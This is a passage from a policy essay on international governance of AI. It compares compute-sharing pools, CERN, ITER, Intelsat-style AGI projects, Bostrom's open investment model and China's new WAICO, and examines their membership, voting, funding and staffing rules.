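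COVAX aimed to deliver 2 billion vaccine doses by the end of 2021 but delivered a little over 900 million. The first doses reached Ghana in February 2021, 11 weeks after Britain began vaccinating, so COVAX's planners were not especially slow. But rich governments had signed contracts with manufacturers while COVAX was still raising money, so their orders came first. COVAX also relied heavily on one Indian manufacturer. When infections surged in India in March 2021, the government held back exports to vaccinate its own population, and deliveries to COVAX resumed only in November.

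By then supply was improving, but in December 2021 alone, poorer countries turned down more than 100 million doses, mostly because the doses were about to expire. Some countries also lacked the refrigerators or staff to use large shipments at short notice.

COVAX still delivered nearly 2 billion doses to 146 countries and territories before it closed at the end of 2023, and Gavi estimates that it prevented 2.7 million deaths in poorer countries. It worked as a charity, distributing what governments gave it, but it could not ration vaccines because governments did not let it decide what they could keep.

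An international chip quota would probably do worse than COVAX. Rich countries had spare doses once they had vaccinated their populations, and they donated much of COVAX's later supply. AI companies can always use more chips to train a larger model or serve more customers. Chips also lose value quickly, so donors would be tempted to give away old ones, as some governments did with vaccines that were about to expire.

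### EuroHPC shares machines it has paid for

The European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking, or EuroHPC, comes closest to what Bridgetown asked for. *Compute for Good* (Bas and Acelas, 2024) describes it as a public-private consortium that pools supercomputing resources. Since 2018, the EU, European governments and some private members have used it to buy supercomputers that no single member could easily have afforded.

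Tying shares to financial contributions avoids much of the dispute over how to divide computing time. The EU paid about half the cost of LUMI, a supercomputer in northern Finland, and received about half its computing time. A group of countries led by Finland paid the rest. Each of them receives time in proportion to its contribution and can allocate that time to its own researchers as it likes.

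Researchers compete for the EU's half by submitting proposals in which they explain what they want to compute and how much time it will take. Staff check that the software will run on the machine, and outside experts score the scientific merit. Winners usually get a fixed amount of computing time to use over a period of up to a year. If a project disappoints, its allocation expires and someone else can use the machine. Unsuccessful applicants can try again at the next deadline, use their national share or rent a commercial machine.

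Small requests can be handled quickly. EuroHPC has a fast lane for companies that need up to 50,000 GPU-hours for AI work, and it aims to give them access within about four working days. A pool of 10,000 GPUs supplies 50,000 GPU-hours every five hours, enough for about 1,750 requests of that size a year. For a university that wants to adapt a speech model to Wolof or Quechua, the number of requests the pool can fill is more relevant than its tiny share of the world's compute.

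Most of EuroHPC's member countries already share a budget, a parliament and a court through the EU, and they are rich enough to pay. A UN pool would not have all of these advantages. In a regional pool for poorer countries, allocating computing time by contribution would give the least to the countries that need it most. Donors would have to fund a share for countries that can pay little, and accept that they would not control that share.

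### What a pool needs, and what a quota cannot have

The experience of the three bodies suggests when an international organisation can allocate a resource well. The organisation should either control the resource, as EuroHPC does, or manage one that users would ruin for one another without coordination, as the ITU does. Its members should agree on the allocation rule before they compete for shares. Recipients should be able to use what they get. Applicants it rejects should have another source to turn to, so that one committee's mistake doesn't end a line of research.

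A voluntary pool with peer review can meet all of these conditions. The donors have agreed to give up the machines, so no one has to seize them. The operators know how busy the pool's chips are. The pool's founding agreement can set the shares, reviewers can choose between similar projects, and a bad award ends after a year. If the pool performs poorly, donors can leave and researchers can go back to whatever they used before.

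Control of the world's commercial compute would meet hardly any of the conditions that make international allocation workable. The allocator would depend on owners and governments that wanted to keep their chips, as COVAX depended on India for vaccines. It would have to choose between countries without a rule they had all accepted, and its decisions would apply to everyone at once. A company that it turned down could not buy chips elsewhere, because the quota would work only if every other source were closed. The objection to international allocation is strong here, and better staff or more data would not weaken it much.

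People who worry about catastrophic risk make a serious case that, whatever the drawbacks of central control, somebody must be able to keep chips from a reckless developer that is close to building a dangerous system. But refusing chips to one developer is a much smaller task than dividing them among everybody, because it requires agreement only that this developer is unsafe, not a ranking of all the others. The governments that control the chip supply could refuse together, as they would under Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement, and a training cap could apply to everyone else without quotas.

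Supporters of a regional pool still have to choose an allocation rule, and they could reasonably mix two. In the three-country example, the members might divide half of the 10,000 GPUs equally and award the other half to strong proposals. The smallest country would get about 2,667, the middle one 3,167 and the largest 4,167. Each country could then start a project, and good proposals would still earn more GPUs. How much to divide equally is a political decision, so the governments that set up the pool should make it themselves in the founding agreement and set a date for reviewing it.

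## Choosing research leaders and running research

A country that wins time on a shared pool of chips still picks its own researchers and research questions. Some proposals go further and would have governments run AI research together. Governments would then jointly decide who heads the laboratory, which organisation builds a given system and what the researchers study. Company boards and founders make most of these decisions now, so an international body would have to decide better than they do.

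### The case against political appointment

Government delegates to international bodies are mostly diplomats and civil servants. Suppose they have to choose between two candidates to lead a laboratory, one who wants to spend its budget on larger models and one who wants to study how current models work. Few delegates could say which plan is better science, so they would be tempted to choose by what they can judge, such as seniority, manner and nationality.

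Some international bodies already choose their leaders partly by nationality. By custom, an American heads the World Bank and a European heads the International Monetary Fund. A government that has bargained for a post has a reason to defend its candidate later, even if that person does the job badly.

Governments might also back one line of research and underfund the others. Japan's government bet on one approach in 1982, when it began a ten-year project to build "fifth generation" computers that would reason by explicit logical rules. It spent roughly 50 billion yen, but modern AI grew out of neural networks instead. A single world laboratory that bet wrongly might have no competitors to overtake it with a better idea, as a company would.

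If a laboratory owned by thirty governments released a dangerous system, each government could blame the others. The victims might not be able to sue, because international organisations usually have immunity from national courts. UN peacekeepers brought cholera to Haiti in 2010, starting an epidemic that killed about 10,000 people. In 2016 an American appeals court ruled that the UN was immune and upheld the dismissal of a lawsuit by victims.

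Governments can pay for a laboratory and leave most of the scientific decisions to scientists. These objections rest on the assumption that governments would make those decisions themselves.

### How CERN picks its leaders and its experiments

Governments have a great deal of power at the top of CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, but very little further down. The *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953) gives each member state one vote in a Council, which sets policy and adopts the budget. Each state sends two delegates, one from its government and one to represent its scientists, according to CERN's *Our Governance*.

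CERN's Council appoints the Director-General by a two-thirds majority of all member states, or 17 of 25, and can dismiss him or her by the same majority. In November 2024 it chose Mark Thomson, a British physicist, for a five-year term from January 2026, as Nikhef's *CERN Council selects Mark Thomson as next Director-General* (2024) reported. Every Director-General so far has been a physicist or an engineer.

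CERN's convention forbids the Director-General and staff to take instructions from any government. A Scientific Policy Committee advises on the research programme. Its members elect new members, whom the Council then appoints for their scientific eminence, "without reference to nationality". This process would make it hard for a government to place a favourite on the committee.

Scientists also choose the experiments. Physicists send proposals to a committee of specialists, such as the one for the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), CERN's biggest accelerator. According to CERN, the committees make recommendations to a Research Board, which makes the decisions and sets the accelerator schedules. CERN's *Minutes of the 233rd Meeting of the Research Board* (2020) show that Fabiola Gianotti, then Director-General, chaired the meeting.

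Collaborations of universities and institutes run the large experiments and elect their own leaders. ATLAS, one of the two biggest, elected Stéphane Willocq of the University of Massachusetts Amherst as its spokesperson, or scientific head, for two years (ATLAS, 2025). The other, CMS, has more than 6,000 members and elected Anadi Canepa to the same post for 2026–2028. ATLAS also elects its physics coordinator. IFAE's *Aurelio Juste elected Physics Coordinator of the ATLAS experiment* (2025) reports that Juste would first serve a year as deputy. ATLAS chose a spokesperson from an American university even though the United States is not a member of CERN and has no vote in its Council.

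In 2000 CERN had to make a scientific choice that diplomats could hardly have made well. It planned to close an accelerator called LEP to make room for the LHC in the same tunnel. That autumn, some physicists at LEP saw hints of the Higgs boson, a particle they had sought for decades, and asked for another year. CERN's scientific advisers were divided, and a delegate with no training in physics could only have guessed which physicists to believe. The Director-General, Luciano Maiani, was a physicist himself, and he decided to close LEP. In 2012 the LHC found the Higgs at a mass that LEP could not have reached.

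CERN's member states keep the most expensive decisions for themselves. Through the Council, they will decide whether to build a 91-kilometre collider, now under study, that would cost about 15 billion Swiss francs. The machine would absorb much of the field's money and talent for decades, so the worry about crowding out other research applies to CERN too. According to CERN Council minutes, a working group on "national personnel returns" met for the first time in 2025, which suggests that members still monitor how many of their own citizens get jobs there.

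### Why ITER is late

ITER is an experimental fusion reactor that China, the EU, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States are building in southern France. Politics influenced its leadership from the start. France and Japan both wanted to host it. In 2005 Japan gave way in return for a fifth of the staff posts (about twice its share of the costs) and European support for a Japanese director general. The first director general was Kaname Ikeda, an ambassador who had trained as a nuclear engineer.

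The members contribute mostly in kind, by having their own industries build parts and ship them to France. Each government wanted its companies to learn the technology, so several members often make the same component. Europe is building five of the nine sectors of the reactor's steel vessel and South Korea four, and the sectors have to fit together to within millimetres.

ITER's members agreed in advance how much credit each part would earn the member supplying it, regardless of what the part ends up costing. This protects the other members from overruns but makes ITER's total cost hard to establish. The system also weakens the director general, because seven domestic agencies hold the contracts with the manufacturers, and each agency answers to its own member.

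When ITER's members signed the agreement in 2006, they expected to start the machine in 2016 and spend about €5 billion on construction. In 2024 ITER's management set the start of research for 2034 and fusion with the intended fuel for 2039. It also added about €5 billion to earlier cost estimates of roughly €20 billion.

Official reviews largely blamed the organisation. In 2013 a management assessment commissioned by ITER's governing council recommended a realistic schedule, fewer senior managers, less bureaucracy and a faster change of director general. It also recommended aligning the interests of the central organisation and the domestic agencies. In 2014 the US Government Accountability Office reported that the estimated cost of the American share had grown by almost $3 billion since 2006, which the US Department of Energy attributed partly to designs that were incomplete when it made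 its first estimates. ITER's management blamed the latest delay on the pandemic and on defects in parts that members supplied, including vessel sectors whose edges were too uneven for the welding machines.

Osamu Motojima, ITER's director general during the 2013 assessment, was a fusion physicist, so appointing an expert had not been enough. His successor, Bernard Bigot, took the job in 2015 on condition that he got a reserve fund and more authority over the domestic agencies. Large new machines often run late even under a single owner, and the LHC went over budget. But ITER's members made the project harder by dividing the work among their industries and giving the director general too little control over it.

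### What AI has in common with particle physics

CERN owns a facility that no member could easily afford alone, and its members pay for it according to their national income. Few of its discoveries have immediate commercial value. CERN's convention also bars military work and requires it to make its results generally available, so members have little reason to keep secrets from one another.

An AI laboratory could own its computers and collect dues in the same way. Belfield thinks the comparison holds for shared infrastructure, because accelerators outgrew the budgets of universities and then of small countries, and AI clusters are doing the same. But he calls the great commercial and military value of frontier AI a "serious disanalogy". Members would have reasons to withhold their own results and steal each other's.

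He finds a closer model in the F-35 fighter, which the American company Lockheed Martin builds in a US-led programme. Allied governments that contribute more money get more technology, better access to subcontracts and earlier deliveries. The F-35 is also notorious for delays and cost overruns, so excluding rivals is not enough to make a joint project run well.

The commercial value of AI research also limits what an appointing body can do, because researchers who dislike a leader can leave for a competitor. Particle physicists who dislike CERN's Director-General have less choice, because no other laboratory has an equivalent of the LHC. When OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and Altman was back within five days. A council of governments could lose an AI laboratory's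 staff if it appointed a leader they did not respect.

Some AI research is closer to particle physics. Working out how models reach their answers takes expensive computing, and researchers can usually publish the methods without giving away a product. An international laboratory could do such work under rules like CERN's, although it would still need companies to let it study their best models.

### A European "CERN for AI"

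Most proposals for a "CERN for AI" are more ambitious. In July 2024, European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen promised to propose a European AI Research Council that would pool resources as CERN does (The Next Web, 2024). The Centre for Future Generations published the fullest plan, *Building CERN for AI*, in early 2025.

The institution would study how to make AI understandable and reliable, then scale up the best ideas into cutting-edge systems. It would also develop applications and hardware. Its first members would be countries in the EU and the wider European Economic Area, with trusted partners such as Britain, Switzerland and Canada. It would have the same EU legal form as EuroHPC and cost €30–35 billion over its first three years, or about seven to eight times CERN's budget each year.

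Programme Directors would choose and run the research, with only the leadership team above them. Each would spend three months refining and defending a plan, and an approved programme would last five to seven years. Some directors would coordinate work at universities and companies, in the style of ARPA, the American defence research agency. Others would lead teams in secure buildings, especially on subjects such as cybersecurity where the results could help attackers.

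The institution would pursue several risky directions at once and expect some to fail. This addresses well the concern that one chosen direction will crowd out the rest. It would be less convincing for the largest training runs, since even this budget might cover only a few of them.

In the Centre for Future Generations' blueprint, national political representatives would make up the governing board. The Centre argues that AI is political anyway, and that a board that only looked neutral would invite covert influence. The representatives would approve strategy and the safety rules, with advice from two independent expert boards, and leave daily decisions to the management. The Centre warns that countries with power over programme funding might favour projects that help their own industries.

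The blueprint says that one advantage of spreading research across Europe is that more member countries would receive money and laboratories. This design would soon lead ministers to compare how many programmes each country had received, much as ITER's members bargained over parts. The institution could guard against this by having its scientific advisers choose the programmes without regard to nationality, as CERN's committee chooses its members.

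Under the plan, the institution would publish its early models. As models became more dangerous, it would license them only to qualified firms, and it would keep the most dangerous ones on its own computers and sell access to them. Its safety framework would set the criteria for moving from one stage to the next. Elected governments have a good claim to approve that framework, because it determines how much risk the public has to accept.

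The European Union has so far done much less. In November 2025 the Commission launched a pilot version of RAISE, the Resource for AI Science in Europe, with €107 million, about 0.3% of what the blueprint proposes. The Centre for Future Generations thinks RAISE could become the research hub of its plan if the Commission designs it well. A commentary in Science|Business accuses the Commission of playing with words and calls for a single European research centre. Even the full sum proposed in the blueprint would be small next to private investment, since Microsoft alone planned to spend $80 billion on infrastructure in 2025.

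### How the United States ran Intelsat

The philosopher William MacAskill thinks a satellite network is a better model than a physics laboratory, because companies will use advanced AI mainly to make money. He and Rose Hadshar tell the history of one such network in Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025). In 1962 the US Congress created a private company, COMSAT, to set up a worldwide satellite system with other countries. Two years later the United States, Canada, Australia, Japan and a group of European countries founded Intelsat to own the system.

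COMSAT managed the system and chose other companies by competition to build the technology. Members' firms could expect contracts in proportion to their countries' investment, but only if they matched their competitors on price and quality. ITER's members, by contrast, divided most of the parts among themselves in advance.

Votes depended on how much each country used the network. The United States started with 60.1 per cent and could never fall below 50.5 per cent, but for fourteen kinds of important decision it needed another 12.5 per cent from its partners. If there was no agreement after 60 days, the requirement for some of these decisions, including budgets and launches, dropped to 8.5 per cent. Canada, Australia and Japan together held exactly that share, so the Europeans could delay these decisions but could not block them if the other three voted with the United States. In practice,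 members made most decisions unanimously.

Intelsat launched its first satellite in 1965 and reached every continent by 1969, in time to broadcast the moon landing. The US government also used it to choose which type of satellite to develop. The telephone company AT&T wanted satellites at medium altitude, which needed expensive ground stations. The government successfully pushed for satellites that stay above one point on the equator, because their cheaper ground stations suited poor countries and the military. So governments can choose a technology well when they know what they want it to do and engineers roughly know how to build it.

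The United States accepted that its dominance would be temporary. A new agreement that took effect in 1973 capped the American vote at 40 per cent and gave COMSAT until 1979 to hand over management. Competition from cables and regional satellites later weakened Intelsat's position, and its members privatised it in 2001.

### "Intelsat for AGI"

In *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (Forethought, January 2026), MacAskill proposes a plan based on this history. He defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people. Nine states would found the project: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The first five already share intelligence, and the other four are home to essential parts of the chip industry. He leaves out Taiwan,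 which makes most of the world's advanced chips, to make China more likely to join later.

The project would own the models and hire one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, to develop them. It would pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than the companies would otherwise attempt. Members would need the project's approval to train any other model with more than 10²⁷ operations, about twice the estimate for Grok 4. They would also have to show that the model could not meaningfully automate AI research.

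Countries that kept to the limit without joining would get a share of the equity, access to the models, and a promise that nobody would use the project's AI against their sovereignty. Countries that broke the limit would lose all AI-related trade. The arrangement would be provisional, with a permanent one due within five years of AGI or in 2045, whichever came first.

MacAskill wants the project to have at least a short monopoly, because a developer without rivals could pause for a few months at a dangerous moment. Critics of a single research direction see the lack of rivals as a danger. The dispute depends partly on whether it is more likely that several companies would ignore a danger they can see in order to stay ahead, or that one project would overlook a danger a rival would have noticed. Hiring two developers with different methods would reduce the risk of overlooking a danger without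 bringing back the race.

The United States would host half of the project's computing power, so the plan needs a way to stop the country from seizing everything. Leaders of all nine founding states would have access to kill switches in the data centres. If the technology allows, the project would also encrypt each model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and give every founder a part. Nobody could decrypt the weights unless six of the nine founders agreed.

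The plan doesn't specify how many founders would have to agree to use a kill switch. If one were enough, New Zealand could halt the project during an unrelated trade dispute. If all nine had to agree, the United States could block a shutdown, which would defeat the switch's purpose.

### Who could outvote the United States?

Votes in the project would follow equity. The United States would have 52 per cent, and the other eight founders would share 15 per cent. The plan reserves 10 per cent for countries that keep to the limit on training, and later investors could buy the remaining 23 per cent.

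Most decisions need a simple majority. If all the equity votes, the United States can therefore carry them alone. Major decisions need two-thirds of the votes. They include choosing the developer, deploying a model, releasing its weights and setting limits on the values it learns. For these the United States is short by

66.7 − 52 = 14.7 percentage points.

To pass a decision, the United States would need another 14.7 points from the other eight founders, who would hold 15 per cent of the vote, or from outsiders, who would hold 33 per cent. If the eight held equal shares of 1.875 per cent, seven of them would add only 13.1 points, so any one of them could block a decision that no outsider supported. But the United States could ignore all eight if it won the 14.7 points from outsiders.

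Not all the equity would vote, however. Companies may buy shares but get no votes, and the project would sell the last 23 per cent in stages. The plan does not explain how to count shares that are unsold or belong to companies. If they drop out of the total, the result changes:

| Equity that votes | American share of the votes | Two-thirds without any ally? |
|---|---|---|
| All of it | 52 ÷ 100 = 52% | No |
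| All except the last 23 per cent | 52 ÷ 77 = 67.5% | Yes |
| The nine founders' only | 52 ÷ 67 = 77.6% | Yes |

Under the draft treaty, the United States could therefore make even major decisions alone before any later investor bought in. The main proposal prevents this by also requiring two-thirds of the founding members, or six of the nine, to agree to a major decision. The draft treaty omits this requirement but should include it, because the allies would otherwise have no reliable influence over the project they were paying for.

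Choosing the developer would still be very hard. Intelsat could tell bidders what a satellite had to do and compare their offers. Nobody can write a comparable specification for AGI, so the founders would largely be choosing whose researchers to trust. Companies they rejected would need the project's approval to train the largest models, and would lobby fiercely to avoid that restriction. Published criteria and a technical jury would help, but governments would still be favoring one company over its competitors.

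The American government would have reasons to join, according to Forethought. Allies could share the cost, contribute researchers and guarantee supplies of chips and chipmaking machines. They could also threaten to withhold the machines. Under the central bargain described in Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), the United States would run the project day to day, and other countries would have real influence over only a few decisions.

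That bargain is more realistic than one vote per country, but it would still require an administration that rejects global AI governance to let its allies block the release of an American company's model. MacAskill thinks opinion could change quickly if leaders came to believe AGI was near. He is tentative about the plan, worries about bureaucracy and concentrated power, and does not currently intend to develop it further.

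### Leaving development to companies

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2025) proposes an alternative that he calls "basically the status quo". One or more AI companies would sell shares to people, funds and governments around the world, including governments that compete with the United States. Each company's host government would regulate it and promise not to seize it. Shareholders would elect the company boards, which would continue to choose the research leaders.

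Algon (2025) estimates in *Open Global Investment* that this would take months to arrange, whereas a new CERN or Intelsat would take years. The arrangement would rely on property law that courts have applied for generations, and AI companies would resist it less than a government takeover of their work.

Bostrom also argues that it would be fairer than a purely American project, which would exclude about 96 per cent of the world's people. He measures the inequality of each with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everybody has the same and 1 when one person has everything. He puts world share ownership at perhaps 0.90 to 0.92, and a project that all Americans owned equally at 0.96. Both distributions are extremely unequal. MacAskill's plan would do more for the poorest countries, because those that kept to the training limit would get some equity without buying it.

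Critics doubt that governments would respect foreign shareholders once AI became vital to national security. China already restricts foreign investment, and the United States might not keep its promises either. Bostrom replies that this concerns whether governments will adopt the model, not whether it is desirable, and that strong demand for American bonds shows that investors still trust the country. But a government that honours its bonds might still seize an AI company in a war, because seizing it would bring an advantage that defaulting on bonds would not.

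Algon also reports the complaint that the model does nothing about misuse or AI that escapes control, and does not lead towards a pause. Bostrom answers that governments can add rules for most of this, and accepts that a pause would need a different proposal. His answer is reasonable, but it means safety would depend on the standards, tests and inspections that governments added.

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI risk, objects that the model would reward company leaders and early investors for making a catastrophe more likely. Bostrom thinks it might be wrong to punish people financially afterwards for following the incentives they had, and prefers moral praise and blame. Praise and blame would only weakly restrain a company whose competitors are about to overtake it. Bostrom accepts that higher taxes would be compatible with the model, but they would not remove the pressure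 to race either. MacAskill's monopoly addresses that pressure directly, provided China does not build a rival, as the Soviet Union did when it launched its own satellite system in 1971.

A company is easier to hold responsible than a group of governments. After the Hugging Face breach, it was clear which company had run the test, and a court could hear a claim against it. But shareholders have less control than the model implies. The founders of Alphabet and Meta hold special shares that let them outvote most other investors, so a foreign pension fund could own part of an AI company and have almost no influence over who leads its research.

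Both philosophers worry that the American government would take over a successful project. MacAskill relies mainly on kill switches and divided weights. Bostrom hopes that wealthy and influential shareholders would resist a seizure, but he also suggests building data centres that run only while enough countries keep sending them signed messages. If nine countries held keys and the computers needed six messages, it would take at least four countries to stop them. MacAskill's project could use the same rule for its kill switches. Engineers would first have to show that the safeguard still worked after soldiers had taken over the building.

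## Membership, voting, money and limits on the mandate

The absence of one clause from MacAskill's draft treaty would let the United States make major decisions alone. Less ambitious organisations also depend on their founding rules, which set who may join, how members vote, who pays, whom the staff answer to and when the mandate ends. Founders settle these rules before the organisation starts work, and changing them later is hard because the members who benefit from them have to agree to the change. WAICO, the new body in Shanghai, is at this stage now.

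### WAICO's first months

China's government proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025. According to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance*, Chinese foreign ministry official Ma Zhaoxu said then that it would start by drafting technical and ethical guidelines and that any willing government could join. Twenty-nine states signed the founding agreement on 16 July 2026. The Chinese foreign ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) describes the organisation as an independent intergovernmental body that follows the purposes of the UN Charter and promotes AI development in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction".

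The original signatories include Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan, Kazakhstan, Serbia and Ethiopia, but no major Western democracy. Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) records that eight more states, among them Vietnam, Iran and Tanzania, signed at the end of July. By November there were 38 signatories. Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC 2026 seals major deals, deepens global ties* (2026) counts official representatives from 102 countries and international organisations at the conference that opened the day after the original signing, so many governments presumably attended without signing.

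WAICO has done mostly paperwork since July. China became the first member to ratify the agreement when its legislature approved it on 6 November, Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026) reported. On 9 November a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, told reporters that China would keep working to get the organisation running, according to Xinhua. Russia's government accepted the agreement on 18 November, the state broadcaster Vesti reported.

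The agreement covers WAICO's aims, functions, structure, decision procedures and membership. Xinhua listed these headings in July but did not describe the organs or the voting rule, or mention money. It gave three priorities for WAICO: helping developing countries build AI skills and get access to the technology, matching countries that need something with countries that can supply it, and supporting the UN's role in governing AI. Joining will not put "unnecessary" limits on a country's own AI development. That makes membership easy to accept, but also suggests WAICO will have little power over its members.

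Chinese officials and state media present WAICO as a remedy for exclusion. CGTN (2026), a state broadcaster, called it a response to the Global South's wish to bridge the digital divide. In November a commentary in China's *Economic Daily* complained that AI governance is fragmented and that developing countries are badly under-represented in it. The complaint about representation is well founded, since the UN Advisory Body counted 118 countries outside every major initiative. The complaint about fragmentation is a little odd in an article that welcomes another organisation, which could fragment governance further.

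*Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues), published by the Asia Society, an American institution, describes two views of WAICO. Critics see it as a parallel body through which China can set standards and make other countries dependent on its technology before the UN agrees on anything binding. Others say its programme closely matches what the UN wants its proposed Global Fund for AI to pay for, so WAICO and the fund could work together. Alvin Wang Graylin, who wrote this part, thinks the critics are right about China's intentions and the others are right about the work itself. He recommends that outsiders seek observer status and join technical work on evaluation instead of boycotting WAICO.

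The suspicion about standards has some support. RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from a communications body of mostly post-Soviet states, lists harmonising technical standards among WAICO's main functions, though it is not one of the three priorities Xinhua lists. Graylin reports that Chinese regulators mostly use "safety" to mean security and control of information. A WAICO standard for safe AI could therefore include rules about what a chatbot may say about politics.

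WAICO's members are joining knowingly and for their own reasons. Ethiopia's technology ministry described its membership as part of a commitment to AI, digital transformation and international cooperation, according to Xinhua's *Ethiopia commits to enhanced global AI cooperation with WAICO membership* (2026). A government with few chips and few engineers gives up little by joining, and the countries that stayed out have offered it little instead.

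### Who may join

WAICO includes China but not the United States, and the network of national testing institutes includes the United States but not China, so neither body could set a worldwide limit on training runs, however good its rules were. A selective body works well when its members control what it is meant to govern. Otherwise, it can write strict rules that the main developers don't have to follow.

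Universal membership is slower, and most universal bodies admit only recognised states. This leaves out Taiwan, where companies package nearly all advanced AI chips. The WHO let Taiwan observe its assembly from 2009 to 2016 but stopped inviting it when relations with Beijing worsened. The World Trade Organization (WTO) avoided the problem by admitting "separate customs territories", and Taiwan has been a member since 2002. An AI body that wanted to keep a register of chips would need a similar clause. China would probably resist it, though it accepted the same arrangement in the WTO.

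Founders can also open membership to all and attach conditions to particular activities. For instance, any state could attend and speak at the yearly meeting, but incident reports would go only to states that file their own.

### Consensus, majorities and weighted votes

When members decide by consensus, no state has to accept a decision it dislikes. This reassures governments considering membership, but it frustrates them later when other members block decisions they want. The WTO's 166 members decide by consensus. The United States blocked every new appointment to the WTO's appeals body until too few judges remained, and the body stopped hearing cases in December 2019. A government that loses a trade dispute can now avoid a final ruling by filing an appeal that nobody will hear.

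Majority voting causes trouble when the majority doesn't provide most of the funding. The *Constitution of the United Nations Educational Scientific and Cultural Organization* (1945) gives each member of UNESCO, the UN's culture and education agency, one vote. In October 2011 the members admitted Palestine by 107 votes to 14, with 52 abstentions. American law barred payments to any UN agency that admitted Palestine as a member, so UNESCO lost 22 per cent of its dues. The members had the right to admit Palestine, but they could not restore the funding by voting. The United States has since left UNESCO and rejoined, and it is due to leave again at the end of December 2026.

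Weighted votes keep large contributors in the room, at the risk of giving one of them a veto. The Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which China proposed and hosts in Beijing, is a useful comparison for WAICO. Under the bank's founding agreement, votes depend largely on how much capital a member has subscribed, and the biggest decisions need three-quarters of all votes. China has about 26.5 per cent, which leaves the other members with

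100 − 26.5 = 73.5 per cent.

They fall 1.5 points short even if they all agree. Britain, France and Germany joined anyway, over American objections, and gained seats that let them influence the bank's lending. But control of the bank may not depend only on formal votes. In 2023 its Canadian head of communications resigned, alleging that Communist Party members dominated the bank. The bank rejected the allegation, and Canada suspended its dealings with the bank.

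Xinhua reports that WAICO's members will respect "sovereign equality". If that means one vote each, China would have one of 38 votes. But China proposed the organization, would host it and would probably be its largest donor, so the other members would need rules on money and staff, as well as votes, to limit its influence.

An AI body might do better to count votes in two groups. The ozone treaty already does this when its parties tighten a limit, and under the 2010 cocoa agreement exporting and importing countries each hold 1,000 votes. One group could be the states that host frontier developers, and the other could be all other members. A proposal would pass only with two-thirds of each group. With five hosts and 150 others, four hosts and 100 others would be enough, so no single state could block a decision and neither group could overrule the other. The first group would be small and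 powerful, and governments would argue about who belonged in it. A published test for membership, such as hosting a training run above a set size, would limit these disputes.

### How donors steered the World Health Organization

Voting rules matter less if members vote on a programme and donors then choose which parts of it to fund. Organisations get money mainly from assessed dues and voluntary gifts. Members must pay the dues and decide together how to spend them. Gifts are often earmarked, which means the donor has chosen their purpose.

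In the early 1970s, membership dues supplied about four-fifths of the WHO's money. In the 1980s its members stopped raising the regular budget in real terms, and voluntary contributions paid for most of the growth after that. By 2020–21, dues made up less than a fifth of the total, and donors had earmarked nearly nine-tenths of their voluntary contributions for particular programmes.

The WHO's budget for 2018–19 set aside about $900 million for polio, almost as much as all members' dues combined. It set aside about $350 million for noncommunicable diseases such as cancer and heart disease, which cause some 70 per cent of deaths. The polio figure is defensible, because the disease was close to eradication and giving up then would have wasted decades of work. But it owed more to what donors such as the US government and the Gates Foundation wanted to fund than to any ranking of diseases by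 the WHO's assembly.

Dues do not protect an organisation from pressure either. In 1985 the United States withheld its dues to the WHO, partly in protest at an essential medicines programme that American drug companies opposed. On 20 January 2025 President Trump ordered a complete withdrawal, complaining about the WHO's handling of Covid-19, political influence on it, and US dues far higher than China's. The withdrawal took effect a year later, with about $260 million unpaid.

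The United States had given the WHO roughly $1.3 billion in 2022–23, more than any other country. The WHO cut its planned core budget for 2026–27 by about a fifth, to $4.2 billion, and planned to cut nearly a quarter of its staff. China promised an extra $500 million over five years. Earmarks had influenced which diseases the WHO worked on, while the American departure changed how much work it could do and which government it had most reason to avoid offending.

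The WHO's members had already started on a remedy in 2022, when they agreed to aim for dues that cover half of the core budget by 2030–31. They approved increases of 20 per cent in 2023 and again in 2025. Another protection is a lower ceiling on what any one member pays, which Olof Palme, the Swedish prime minister, suggested for the UN in 1985. If an AI body had dues of $60 million a year and its largest member paid 22 per cent, it would lose $13.2 million a year if that member left. With a ceiling of 10 per cent, it would lose $6 million. But the other members would have to pay more from the start, and poorer ones may not be able to.

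The UN's two AI bodies are more exposed to donor influence than the WHO was, because resolution 79/325 left any extra funding to donors. WAICO may be even more exposed. At the July conference, Xi Jinping offered developing countries 5,000 AI training places over five years, or about seven a year for each of the 134 countries in the developing-country bloc at the UN. He also offered cooperation centres with regional groups such as the African Union, and Caixin Global reported a plan to deploy a Chinese weather-warning system in 30 countries. China can decide who receives these gifts. If WAICO comes to depend on gifts like these, its other members will have little to decide by voting.

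Voluntary donations are enough for some purposes, such as a shared pool of computing power, where losing a donor only makes the pool smaller. An incident desk that must be staffed around the clock, or a scientific panel that may criticise a donor's companies, needs funding from membership dues.

### Whose staff are they?

An independent secretariat hires its own staff, who promise to take no instructions from any government. A seconded secretariat borrows officials from governments, which usually keep paying them. Secondment brings in expertise quickly, but it favours countries that can spare experts.

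In the 1990s governments lent the UN's peacekeeping headquarters more than a hundred military officers free of charge. Developing countries objected that rich countries were in effect buying posts there, and in 1997 the General Assembly ordered the UN to stop accepting them. In 2000 a UN review panel under the Algerian diplomat Lakhdar Brahimi found that headquarters had 32 officers providing military planning and guidance to 27,000 troops. The Assembly had ended the rich countries' unfair influence but had not funded enough staff to replace the officers they had lent.

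This problem would be worse for an AI body. It could not match the salaries at AI companies, and someone who had last tested a model three years earlier would be of limited use. It would need to borrow people from national AI institutes, and perhaps from companies. Permanent staff should hold the senior posts and sign the reports, and nobody on loan should assess a model from their own employer or country. Dues could pay the salaries of staff on loan from poorer countries, which would address the complaint that developing countries made in the 1990s.

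### How mandates grow, and how they end

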